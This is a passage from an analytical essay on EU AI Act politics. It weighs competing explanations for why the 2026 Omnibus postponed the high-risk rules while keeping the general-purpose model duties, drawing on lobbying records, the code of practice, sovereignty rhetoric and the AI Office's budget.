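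More importantly, this fight was about exemptions. Negotiators had already agreed on the new dates before the April talks, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The clearest evidence of national lobbying is therefore about a side issue, and the postponement itself met little resistance. The cost explanation can account for this, because nearly every government had affected companies at home and none had much reason to object. But the readiness explanation also predicts easy agreement, so the lack of a fight over dates does not favour either explanation.

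### What large technology companies asked for

The public record from the end of the negotiations contains little sign that American developers campaigned to delay the model rules. If they had, and had failed because they lacked a European sponsor, that would strongly support the cost explanation.

On the morning of the deal, CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, welcomed the high-risk delay as "the bare minimum". It criticised the negotiators for keeping the duty to register systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk category, and for refusing a 12-month grace period on labelling AI-generated content. It did not mention the systemic-risk duties, or the fines that model developers would face from August. One press release can't show what companies asked for in private, and a lobby group may stop repeating a request that has already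 been refused. But the Commission would be able to impose fines three months later, so this would have been an obvious time to object.

The large companies did get some of what they wanted. The delay to the high-risk rules applies wherever the provider is based, so an American seller of recruitment software gains as much time as a German one. A company that builds a system on its own model will also deal mainly with the AI Office instead of up to 27 national authorities, and the Commission expected this to reduce the company's costs.

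Makers of chatbots and image generators did worse on labelling than under the Commission's draft. The draft gave them until 2 February 2027 to add machine-readable marks to the output of generative AI systems already on the market, but Parliament and the Council brought the deadline forward to 2 December 2026. This fits the idea that elected politicians had less sympathy for these companies than for machine builders. It could equally reflect the recent scandal over sexual deepfakes made with xAI's chatbot Grok, which had led the same politicians to add a new ban.

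Many European companies build products on American models and benefit from the duty on developers to document how those models work. The European Commission announced a dedicated channel through which such companies can report developers that break the rules in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). On a simple count of costs and benefits, firms like Airbus and Mercedes-Benz should have wanted the model duties to start on time. Their chief executives nevertheless signed the July 2025 letter asking for a pause that covered models as well. At that point, European industry was asking for more than its costs would explain, and the EU delayed only the high-risk rules.

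### Mistral, the European exception

Mistral is the clearest case of a European company that could face costs of its own under the systemic-risk rules. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named five companies whose models the new rules would cover, and Mistral was the only one from Europe.

During the original negotiations on the AI Act in late 2023, France and Germany led an effort to drop the proposed rules for foundation models, as general-purpose models were then called. They argued that the rules would hurt domestic companies like Mistral. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended one meeting early over the dispute, and Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member, told IAPP that the Act's chances had looked like "0% or 10%" that day. The final Act kept the rules. The episode is good evidence that the companies' nationality mattered, because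 two governments with a developer to protect were willing to risk the whole law.

The Council's mandate left the model duties alone, and in the last week of talks France supported Germany on industrial products. On this view, France should have tried again on the model duties in 2026, because Mistral's chief executive had signed the July 2025 letter and the Omnibus let governments reopen the Act.

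Raising the threshold could have helped Mistral without helping its largest competitors. Epoch estimates that Mistral's two models on the list took about 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, just above the threshold, while xAI's Grok-3 took some 22 times as many as the larger of them. On those mid-2025 figures, a threshold of 5 × 10^25 would have freed both Mistral models from the presumption of systemic risk while leaving the largest American models subject to it. Newer Mistral models may be larger, and the Commission could still have designated one individually. But a government that mainly wanted to protect its own developer would have had good reason to propose such a change, and the final law doesn't contain one. By 2026, either the duties worried Mistral less than the 2023 draft had, or its complaints no longer persuaded the French government.

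## The view that the code of practice made retreat costly

On 3 July 2025 the heads of Mistral and Black Forest Labs signed the open letter asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act. By 1 August Mistral had signed the code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), and Black Forest Labs also signed it. Another explanation for the EU's choice is that, after companies like these had signed, both the Commission and the developers had something to lose if the model rules were suspended. When the Commission drafted the Omnibus that autumn, it had a finished code signed by several leading developers, while the high-risk rules had no finished standards and no signatories.

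### How the code came about

In autumn 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. Those in charge of the safety chapter described themselves as "independent AI experts with experience in industry, academia, and policymaking" in a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The process had nearly 1,000 participants, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

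The chairs published drafts in November and December 2024 and a third in March 2025. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained two commitments for all developers of general-purpose models and 16 more for developers of models with systemic risk. It also included a standard form where a company could document its model in one place.

The final code, published on 10 July, has chapters on transparency and copyright for every developer of a general-purpose model, and a chapter on safety and security for the few developers subject to the systemic-risk rules. By 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, had confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance.

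Companies that sign the code have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance by other methods, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

### Who signed and who did not

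Euronews counted about 26 companies among the first signatories of the code. By September 2026 the European Commission's list had 21, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. Accexible, a small firm listed in April, was no longer on it. The large developers that signed in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, were all still listed.

Most of the 21 are smaller companies with no direct stake in the systemic-risk rules. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of developers probably above the computing threshold gives a better idea of how far the code's safety chapter reaches:

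| Position on the code | Developers on Epoch AI's list |
|---|---|
| Signed in full | Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI |
| Not among the signatories | Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Zhipu |

Five of the 12 developers have accepted the code's safety chapter. Some of the others may not sell such models in the EU, and signatories such as Amazon and Microsoft may have passed the threshold since. Still, neither Meta nor any of the Chinese developers has signed.

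Some companies signed with reservations. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* expressed hope that the code would help Europeans get good AI tools quickly, and said that the final version served Europe's economic goals better than the first. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reported that Google remained critical of the effect on European competitiveness. xAI said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. xAI has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

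Meta refused to sign the code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

### What a retreat would have cost

The claim that the Commission had put too much work into the code of practice to delay the rules could mean that officials were reluctant to waste past work, that keeping the finished code took little effort, or that the companies using it had come to support the rules. These reasons differ in how sound they are and in how much evidence there is for them.

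Economists call reluctance to waste past work the sunk-cost fallacy. Nobody can recover the nine months spent drafting the code, so a rational decision-maker ignores them and compares only the future benefits and drawbacks of each option. A government that finishes an unneeded bridge because it is already half built makes this mistake.

No public statement shows the Commission reasoning this way about the code. When Regnier ruled out a pause in July 2025, he did not mention the work that had gone into the code. But officials would be unlikely to admit to such a motive, so their silence is weak evidence against it.

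Keeping a finished code is rational because it takes little further work. Developers could already use the text, and a pause would have postponed the benefits without recovering the work spent on drafting. A long pause could also have made the code less useful. Its safety chapter describes state-of-the-art practices, which change quickly, so the Commission might have had to revise it before the duties resumed.

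The code does need upkeep. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that tries to make companies apply it consistently. In October 2026, 15 months after the code came out, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret one commitment, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The report distinguishes four roles, from owning a risk to providing independent assurance, and includes a detailed checklist for assigning them. Although this is a lot of work on one commitment, the report explains a finished text, which the high-risk rules did not have.

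### Whether signatories wanted the rules to stay

Companies that had adapted to the code may also have become a new group with an interest in keeping the rules. Signing gives them an easy way to prove compliance, which is of little use unless the duties are in force. A pause would also have freed competitors that had done less to prepare. Companies would have learned that early cooperation goes unrewarded, at a time when the Commission wanted them to join another code, on labelling AI-generated content.

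Some signatories did adapt to the code. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. The Omnibus was already law by then, so the statement is evidence that OpenAI adapted, not that it tried to influence the negotiations.

It is less clear that signatories would have opposed a pause. They too would have been free to stop running evaluations and reporting incidents, which costs money every year. A company that follows the code only because the law requires it should welcome a pause. One that would keep up the same practices anyway, because of its customers or its own safety policy, has more reason to want its rivals bound too. Google's reservations suggest that signing the code doesn't show a company would keep up these practices without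 the law.

The best evidence comes from Meta, the company that refused to sign the code. In December 2025, a month after the Commission published its draft, Meta sent proposed amendments to Estonia's justice ministry. In its *Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), Meta asked for a pause in the whole Act, explicitly including the rules on general-purpose models. It also asked to delay Article 101, which covers fines for model developers, until 2 August 2028.

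Meta's request fits the idea that the code had divided the industry. Meta was the leading developer that had not signed the code, and it asked for a pause, while the public record contains no similar request from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI during the Omnibus negotiations. But this evidence rests on one letter, and other developers could have made similar requests in private or through trade associations.

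The letter is also relevant to this view because it shows that an American developer asked for relief from the model rules and did not get it. Meta had no home government in the Council to take up its request, and several of its main competitors had accepted the code. Either fact could have been enough to defeat the request.

Companies' signing of the code cannot explain the Commission's first refusal to pause the model rules, because Regnier announced that refusal six days before the code came out. If signatories had any influence, it began with the drafting of the Omnibus in the autumn.

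### Draghi's case for pausing only one stage

Mario Draghi made the clearest public case for treating the two sets of rules differently. Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former president of the European Central Bank, had written a report on European competitiveness that the Commission was trying to put into practice. On 16 September 2025, two months before the Omnibus proposal, he spoke at a Commission conference on the progress made since his report.

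In *Five takeaways for tech from Draghi's speech*, Markeviciute quotes Draghi as calling the AI Act "another source of uncertainty" but saying that its first rules had "landed without major complications". He said that codes of practice "signed by most major developers" and the Commission's guidelines had "clarified responsibilities". But he said that the EU should pause the stage covering high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and health "until we better understand the drawbacks".

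Draghi argued that the EU should leave the model rules alone because developers knew what to do and most of the important ones had agreed to do it. He did not cite the effort behind the code as a reason. His remarks therefore support the idea that a working code was worth keeping, and he treated the signatures as part of what made it work.

Draghi wanted to pause the high-risk rules to learn more about their drawbacks, so a complete set of standards would not necessarily have satisfied him. The Commission later cited a different reason, the lack of standards and authorities.

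Draghi also asked for less in the speech than many businesses had wanted. *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act* (Nugent, 2025) places the speech after two open letters calling for a pause in the Act's rollout, one in June from start-ups and investors, including Synthesia and Lovable, and the chief executives' letter of July. By September the code was out and most leading Western developers had signed it, and Draghi left the model rules out of his request.

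The idea did not originate with Draghi, however, since Virkkunen was already considering it in July. Draghi also said little about how well the code worked. Markeviciute notes that he did not examine in depth the code's implications for legal certainty or for developers' use of training data.

### Effort and completion

Effort alone was not enough to protect a start date. The EU postponed the high-risk rules even though the Commission had requested standards for them well over a year before it appointed the code's chairs.

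This comparison weakens the sunk-cost explanation less than it first appears to, because the delay did not waste the work on standards and may have preserved some of its value. If the high-risk duties had begun on time, companies would have had to develop their own methods, and some would have had little reason to switch once the standards arrived. An official who wanted to avoid wasting past work could therefore also have supported the delay.

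For the rules on labelling AI-generated content, the Commission was also relying on a code of practice instead of standards, but that code was unfinished. In April 2026 BSA, a software trade association, was still complaining of "unclear obligations, pending the development of a Code of Practice". Parliament and the Council gave systems already on the market four more months to comply. They gave no extension under the rules for the most capable models, whose code was complete.

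The comparison is imperfect because the labelling delay was short and did not cover new systems, and because recital 38 justifies it by the time providers needed to adapt. But like the comparison with standards, it suggests that having a finished document companies could use mattered more than the amount of work behind it.

This explanation is therefore close to the official one, which is about whether companies were ready to comply. It adds that signing the code may help explain why some companies may have stopped asking for a delay. Mistral is the obvious example, and its decision to sign may be one reason France did not try again in 2026 to weaken the model rules, although there is no direct evidence of the link.

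### The power that the Commission gave up

The Omnibus's only change to the model chapter reduced the formal status the code could acquire. Under the original Article 56(6), the Commission could approve a code of practice through an implementing act and give it "general validity" within the EU. The code would then have had official standing beyond the companies that chose to sign it.

The Commission's draft deleted this power, and so did the final law. In recital 41, the European Parliament and Council reasoned that approving codes in this way was not strictly necessary, given their limited legal effect. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the duties in the Act and publish its conclusion. Developers can still rely on a code that passes.

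If the Commission had been determined to get the most out of its past investment, it would have had good reason to keep that power. Giving it up is further evidence against the sunk-cost explanation. The evidence is not very strong, though, because the Commission was under pressure to find things to simplify.

For the signatories, the deletion was a small loss. Meta can keep using its own methods without the risk that the Commission will extend the code to the whole industry. Suspending the legal duties themselves, as Meta had asked, would have been a much bigger concession.

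The change fits best with the idea that the Commission wanted to keep a useful code with little difficulty. Formal approval would have required a vote by national representatives, which could have reopened arguments about the text. Under Article 56(9), which the Omnibus left unchanged, the Commission can still write common rules for model developers if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. Signatories therefore have a reason to make the code work, since the Commission could otherwise replace it with rules that bind all model developers.

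## The view that Europe kept rules aimed at American firms

Most developers of the most capable models are American, which helps explain why few European politicians tried to protect them from the rules. A bolder explanation is that the EU wanted to keep some control over these companies because Europeans depend on their technology. Once the US government had objected to the rules, relaxing them would also have looked like giving in to American pressure.

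The rules give the EU leverage over American developers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand evaluations of a model, restrict its access to the EU market and fine its developer up to 3% of global revenue, wherever the company is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Refusing an information request can itself bring a fine. Nagrath (2026), writing for a US think tank, objects to this reach, arguing in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* that the Act burdens American companies disproportionately because they are the leading suppliers of both models and systems to the EU, and that this could make it harder for the United States to stay ahead of China.

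European leaders' statements and actions are better evidence of why they kept these rules than whom the rules affect, because lawmakers may keep a rule that falls mainly on American companies for other reasons.

### How European leaders used the word

European politicians mostly defend their power over technology companies in general terms. The non-binding *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* defines sovereignty as the ability to act autonomously, which "involves setting and enforcing our own legal framework".

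At a Franco-German meeting in Toulon on 29 August 2025, Merz called the way the EU regulates its digital markets "an expression of European sovereignty" and said "we are not going to accept threats", according to Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*. He said that if Europeans improved their rules, they would do it in their own interests.

Three days later Virkkunen wrote of the EU's technology rules, "I will keep enforcing them, for our kids, citizens and businesses" (AFP, 2025). When the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act began, Fortune (2026) quoted her on the need for AI that people and businesses "can understand and trust". That autumn, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), she argued that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, and said the EU would keep enforcing its rules. She did not give the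 developers' nationality as a reason for the rules in any of these remarks about AI.

Members of the European Parliament came closer to the surrender argument. In March 2025 the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act sent Virkkunen the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025). They objected that the latest draft of the code of practice made it voluntary for developers to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They wrote that it was more important than ever for the EU to stand strong "in the current geopolitical situation". Fortune (2025) reported that they feared the EU was diluting its rules under pressure from American technology companies and the Trump administration.

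The Omnibus raised similar fears. Armangau and Genovese (2025) report in *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* that members who spoke anonymously to Euronews in November 2025 expected it to benefit large American companies in the end. Politicians from groups including The Left and the liberal Renew said they would vote against it. But they objected to the whole package, including the high-risk delay. The fear of giving in to American companies did not stop Parliament from backing that delay, which many European companies also wanted, by a large majority four months later.

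### What the US government objected to

The clearest American intervention against the model rules came in April 2025, seven months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reports that the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments, arguing that they should not adopt the code of practice as it then stood. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli) adds that US officials called the code excessively burdensome, raised concerns about the AI Act as a whole and offered the EU the help of their technology experts.

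The letter is not public, and it is uncertain how much the Americans asked for. PYMNTS reported that they wanted the EU to pause the Act's phased introduction until it had dealt with their objections. Volpicelli and colleagues, whose sources were familiar with the letter, do not mention that request. If the Americans did make it, the pause would have covered high-risk systems as well as models.

The Commission carried on with the code (Agence Europe, *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*). An AI Office official said in May that American companies did not seem to have changed their attitude to the code since Trump took office (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*).

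Most of the louder disputes were about two other laws, the Digital Services Act, which covers harmful content on online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the market power of the largest technology companies. In January 2025 Trump described EU technology regulation as "a form of taxation". In April the EU fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million under its competition rules, which a White House spokesman called "economic extortion". Jim Jordan, a senior Republican in the House of Representatives, sent EU leaders a series of letters complaining that their policies restricted Americans' free speech.

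The US government also made trade threats. The Polish Institute of International Affairs' *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation* says that Washington backed its criticism of EU digital rules with threats of high tariffs when Europeans were also worried about losing American military protection. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) describes threats of sanctions and retaliation wherever European rules endangered American companies' revenue or dominance. Both analyses link the threats to EU digital regulation in general, and neither mentions a demand to suspend the duties on AI models.

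American pressure on AI rules became more public in 2026. On 1 September Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, launched the Carolina Principles at a G20 meeting, urging governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission sent its first information requests under the AI Act to more than 30 AI providers the same day. Virkkunen played down the conflict, telling Axios that "the differences are not so big" in practice because Americans get similar protections through the courts and state laws. The Omnibus was already in force by then, so this exchange is evidence of how firmly the Commission enforces the rules, not of why lawmakers kept them.

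### What France and Germany asked for in Berlin

France and Germany hosted a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, the day before the Commission published the Omnibus. Ministers from 23 other member states attended. If the two governments valued the AI Act as a way to control American companies, the summit was an obvious occasion to say so.

France and Germany used the Sovereignty Summit to ask for a delay. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, backed a 12-month freeze on the obligations for high-risk systems, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. Brandstätter (2025), in *12-month delay for EU AI Act’s high-risk regime*, confirms that Germany wanted the same. heise online's *Sovereignty Summit* describes the request as covering large language models, but the other reports and the German government's earlier proposals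 refer to the high-risk rules. The Commission's draft the next day proposed a longer delay of up to 16 months for Annex III systems.

Le Hénanff's reason was that the United States and China were leading the AI race. "We simply cannot afford to hinder our companies' ability to innovate," she said. Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, said companies should build their products first and then take their safety very seriously. In heise online's *European Digital Summit*, he also complained that Europe had been merely a customer and spectator for too long. His government's summary of the event, *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*, defines digital sovereignty as "removing bureaucratic hurdles and creating practical rules" to promote innovation.

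*AI Act Omnibus*, by Germany's main industrial federation, the BDI, presents the May 2026 deal as a matter of "technological sovereignty" and lists the longer deadlines for high-risk systems as relief for industry.

Sovereignty could therefore mean enforcing European rules on foreign companies or freeing European companies to compete with them. A politician who believed in both would have relaxed the high-risk rules and kept the model rules. The EU did this, which makes the sovereignty view attractive. But if the EU had suspended the model rules instead, leaders could also have cited sovereignty, saying they were giving Mistral a chance to catch up, so the idea cannot explain why lawmakers kept those rules.

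Germany's requests are more informative. In October 2025 its government sent the EU more than ten pages of proposed changes to digital laws, including a one-year delay for high-risk systems under both annexes. According to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*, the government also wanted the criteria for classifying a model as a systemic risk to depend on more than computing power. *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, from German industry, similarly calls for new systemic-risk thresholds and a delay of at least 24 months for the high-risk rules.

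New criteria could have either exempted some American models or brought more of them under the rules. But nothing in heise online's account suggests that Germany wanted more control over American developers, and the Omnibus did not change the criteria.

### What American companies stood to gain

On the day it proposed the AI Omnibus, the Commission also proposed the data omnibus, a separate law that would make it easier to use personal data for AI. It would change the rules on pseudonymised data, in which a code or alias replaces details such as a person's name. Suppose a clinic replaces patients' names with codes, keeps the list that links the two, and gives the coded records to an AI developer. EU law currently treats such records as personal data. Under the proposal, they might no longer count as personal data for the developer if it had no reasonable means of identifying the patients.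 The developer could then use them without following data protection law.

A second change would help developers whose training data contains sensitive information, such as people's health or political opinions. The law generally bans processing such data, and the proposal would add an exception for when it is present only incidentally. The EU's data protection authorities supported this exception but wanted clearer limits and safeguards. They opposed the change concerning pseudonymised data, which they said went "far beyond a technical amendment".

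The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, argues that looser rules could entrench foreign companies in markets they already dominate, because new definitions create uncertainty and loopholes that large companies have the lawyers and money to exploit. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, warned the Commission against "creating new advantages for foreign tech incumbents".

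This is a plausible argument about incentives, but the Centre does not measure who would gain. Mistral and European hospitals or manufacturers that train their own models could use the same exceptions. When the Centre published its analysis in March 2026, Parliament and the Council had not begun negotiating the data omnibus, so the proposal is evidence only of the Commission's priorities.

A related change in the AI Omnibus lets more companies process sensitive data to detect and correct bias in AI. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in *AI Omnibus deal* that the two laws together risk making the use of sensitive data normal instead of exceptional.

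Either change would be surprising from a Commission determined to restrain American developers. Officials could consistently have wanted both to supervise powerful models and to give all developers more data. But if their main concern had been the developers' nationality, they would have had reason to seek data rules that helped European companies without helping larger American rivals.

PISM goes further than the Delors Centre and claims that the EU adopted the AI Omnibus under American pressure. It argues that the Omnibus mainly benefits the largest providers, "almost exclusively American", which lobbied hardest and whose models dominate high-risk applications. It also argues that European companies lost the predictable rules they had invested in and the chance to compete on certified quality. It cites a figure of €151 million a year for the digital industry's lobbying in Brussels, up by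 more than a third in two years.

American companies benefit from the high-risk delay, but PISM's account does not explain the rest of the law well. If American pressure had determined the outcome, the model rules should have been the first to be dropped, since they apply to American developers most directly. None of the main Omnibus changes that PISM lists relieves those developers of their systemic-risk duties. PISM also does not show that American companies lobbied harder than European ones for the high-risk delay, which European chief executives and the French and German governments had publicly requested.

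### Why fear of retaliation did not save the developers

European leaders worried about how the US government would react to new measures. According to a reporter's account of the Berlin summit, Merz discussed a German levy on digital platforms and said that once its design was settled, the question would arise of how far it "might trigger reactions from the USA". Unlike the levy, which needed a new decision that could provoke the US government, the model rules were already law, and the EU could keep them by doing nothing.

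A concession on AI models would also have gained the EU little. The US government had new grievances over the EU's competition and platform laws, including large fines. No American company had yet been fined under the model rules, so Trump had no such fine to cite as an example. Suspending those rules would not have refunded Apple's or Meta's fines or settled the argument about free speech.

Meta was the only leading American developer known to have asked for a pause, and several had signed the code.

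American objections may have made the model rules harder to relax. Merz's position in Toulon allowed changes that Europeans wanted for themselves, and the high-risk delay qualified because European companies had campaigned for it. Opponents could more easily have portrayed a pause for model developers, after the US Mission's letter, as a concession to Trump. This is the most convincing part of the sovereignty view, but it is an inference, since none of the leaders quoted here gave it as a reason for leaving the model rules out of the Omnibus.

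The pressure may have influenced the code's content more than the start date. The Act's negotiators were already complaining in March 2025, before the US Mission's letter became public, that the draft had become weaker. Google preferred the final version to the first. However, many participants had asked for changes, so this evidence does not show that the US government obtained them.

### A motive or a permission

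Lawmakers could have kept the model rules because they wanted to bind American companies. They could also have left the rules alone because nobody with much influence in Europe would be burdened by them, which would have allowed the decision without motivating it. Both explanations fit the same dates, but a wish to bind American companies should have left more evidence in speeches, proposals and negotiating positions.

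France and Germany were willing to challenge American companies. In a joint paper at the Berlin summit, they complained of "predatory practices" in the cloud and AI markets. They wanted the EU to apply the Digital Markets Act to cloud services and to examine AI under the same law. They looked to that law, rather than the AI Act's systemic-risk rules, to deal with American market power.

Their later statements follow the same pattern. In the Council of the EU's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), a note to the other member states, they warn about dependence on "a limited number of international providers" and mention simpler rules, data protection and cybersecurity, but not the AI Act. The *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) is dated 17 June, the day after Parliament approved the Omnibus deal. It favours technology suppliers whose parent company has its headquarters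 in the EU or, under certain conditions, in a trusted partner country, so the two governments distinguished openly between companies by nationality when they wanted to. This paper does not mention the AI Act either.

Governments' comments on the Omnibus suggest the same. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects 21 member states' replies to a February consultation. Seven opened with general remarks, mostly about the negotiating timetable, the high-risk dates and the proposed ban on sexual deepfakes. None of the seven used these remarks to defend the model rules or ask for their suspension, though Germany referred back to its October paper.

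Ireland's reply supported further discussion of a German suggestion to extend the deadline in Article 113(b) for setting up national authorities. The same provision sets the start date for the model chapter. Governments were thus willing to reopen that provision to give themselves more time, but the remarks contain no suggestion of doing the same for model developers.

The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to extend the code of practice to developers that had not signed it. Lawmakers intent on binding American companies would have had good reason to keep that power.

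The evidence therefore suggests much more strongly that the developers' being American made the model rules easier to keep than that it was the reason for keeping them. Private motives may have differed from public ones, and some members of Parliament plainly wanted to resist American pressure. But there is almost no sign that the people who wrote and amended the Omnibus kept the rules because the developers were American.

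Lawmakers' freedom to keep the model rules also only partly explains why they did so. Keeping the rules carried some risk for Europeans, because the United States might have responded with tariffs that hurt European exporters. By 2026, though, DIGITALEUROPE was not asking for a pause in the model rules, and lawmakers could give European industry much of what it wanted without changing them.

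## The view that the Commission protected its own AI Office

The Commission drafted the Omnibus, so it was the first to decide to leave the model rules alone. It also enforces those rules, through its AI Office, whereas national authorities were due to enforce most of the high-risk rules. Critics could therefore argue that, in choosing which rules to delay, the Commission protected its own staff's work. Organisations rarely propose to shrink their own role, and suspending the model duties in November 2025 would have taken away the AI Office's main task less than nine months before it gained the power to fine developers.

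The Commission also stood to gain authority, since in the same draft it proposed to make its AI Office the only supervisor of several hundred AI systems that companies build on their own models or run inside large online platforms.

### The advantage of writing the first draft

Only the Commission can propose most EU laws. This gives it what political scientists call agenda-setting power, or influence over which options the other institutions vote on. In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled an official who proposes a public budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending reverts to a fixed level. The worse that level is for voters, the further the official can depart from what most of them want and still win.

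Without the Omnibus, the Annex III duties would have started in August 2026, before companies had the standards. Governments that wanted the delay therefore had a reason to accept other parts of the package, including a bigger AI Office, if arguing about them would have held up the law.

The Commission was in a weaker position than the official in the model, because Parliament and the Council can amend its proposals. Under Article 293 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, however, the Council needs unanimity to change a proposal against the Commission's wishes, except at the last stage of a long negotiation.

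Agenda-setting power helps the Commission get what it wants, but researchers disagree about what that is. Mark Pollack, in *The Engines of European Integration* (2003), treats it as an organisation that generally seeks more powers for the EU and for itself. Miriam Hartlapp, Julia Metz and Christian Rauh studied how the Commission drafts laws in *Which Policy for Europe?* (2014) and found that officials sometimes sought new powers, but sometimes wanted to solve a technical problem or advance a policy they believed in. Any of these motives could lead an official to enlarge the AI Office, so evidence of the motive has to come from the details of the draft.

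### What the draft gave the AI Office

The most important detail is the change to Article 75. The original Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying model. The draft would have let only the AI Office, and not national authorities, supervise these systems. It would also have extended this exclusive power to AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. These services have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission already supervises them under the Digital Services Act.

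The AI Office would supervise chatbots from companies that train their own models, as well as the recommendation systems of large social networks. National authorities would still supervise recruitment tools that software firms build on other companies' models, as well as AI in Annex I products such as medical devices.

The European Commission estimated that the AI Office would supervise at least 230 systems and up to 100 more inside platforms, plus hundreds of smaller tools that platforms use. It warned that the spread of AI agents could make the number much higher. It wanted 53 full-time posts for this work, including 15 filled by existing staff. Three posts would be for a "sandbox" in which companies can test new systems under supervision, and the other 50 would be for enforcement. If there were 330 larger systems, each enforcement post would cover six or seven on average.

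The best support for the self-interest view is in the financial statement attached to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The Commission argued that the AI Office should take on these systems because it already knew how to evaluate models, and that combining the two jobs would create a "unique concentration of specialized knowledge and capabilities". Suspending the model rules would have undercut this argument, because the AI Office would have been asking for hundreds of new systems just as its work on models stopped. If the Commission wanted the larger role, it therefore had a reason not to suspend the model rules.

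Other details fit this view less well. William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), a classic account of self-interested officials, assumes that they try to maximise their budgets. The Commission planned to pay for the extra work mostly by moving money within the EU's existing digital programme. All 38 additional posts were for external staff, such as contract employees and experts on loan from national governments. This was a modest request, although an organisation can want more authority without wanting more money.

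The draft also removed several of the Commission's powers to adopt detailed rules, including its power over the code of practice. The others covered codes on labelling AI-generated content, the monitoring of high-risk systems after sale, and payments to scientific experts. These losses were small compared with authority over hundreds of systems, but an organisation that only wanted more power would have had no reason to propose them.

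### Whether centralising saved money

The obvious reply to the self-interest view is that one central team is cheaper than 27 national ones. The European Commission assumed that ten member states would each need a team of ten, namely the five largest and five others with active AI industries. The other 17 would need one specialist each:

(10 × 10) + (17 × 1) = 117 posts

It compared these with 55 posts in the AI Office and priced every post at €60,000 a year, or €30 an hour:

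(117 − 55) × €60,000 ≈ €3.7 million a year

This calculation uses 55 posts, but the Commission requested 53 and did not explain the difference. Correcting the number would raise the saving by only €120,000.

The salaries matter more. In the financial statement, the Commission budgeted about €5.8 million for the 53 posts in 2027, which is roughly €109,000 each. Its own staff would therefore cost nearly twice as much as the savings estimate assumed. The result also depends heavily on the size of the ten larger national teams:

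| Assumptions | Yearly saving |
|---|---|
| 117 national and 55 central posts, all at €60,000 (the Commission's estimate) | €3.7 million |
| The same, but with 53 central posts | €3.8 million |
| 53 central posts at their budgeted cost | €1.2 million |
| The same, with national teams of eight instead of ten | Almost nothing |

The estimated saving could also be too low, since the Commission called 117 posts the absolute minimum and larger national teams would increase the saving. But even the original €3.7 million is only about 1% of what the Commission expected the whole AI Omnibus to save.

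One of the better arguments for centralising is that companies usually launch systems built on large models in every member state at once, so 27 authorities could examine the same chatbot and reach different conclusions. Another is that specialists are scarce, and governments compete for them with private companies. The Commission says that many member states asked for more centralisation because they struggled to find the money and staff, and that Parliament pressed for it during the negotiations on the original Act. The Commission is an interested party, but Parliament and the Council later accepted most of the transfer, which makes the Commission's account more believable.

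### The power to start the high-risk rules

Delaying the high-risk rules could have suited a Commission that wanted influence, because its draft would have given it some control over when they began. A countdown of six or 12 months would have started once the Commission decided that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available.

The draft did not define "adequate". The measures could include standards, common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines, so the Commission could have written the guidelines and then judged whether they were adequate. The new clause set no deadline for the decision and did not require a vote by member states.

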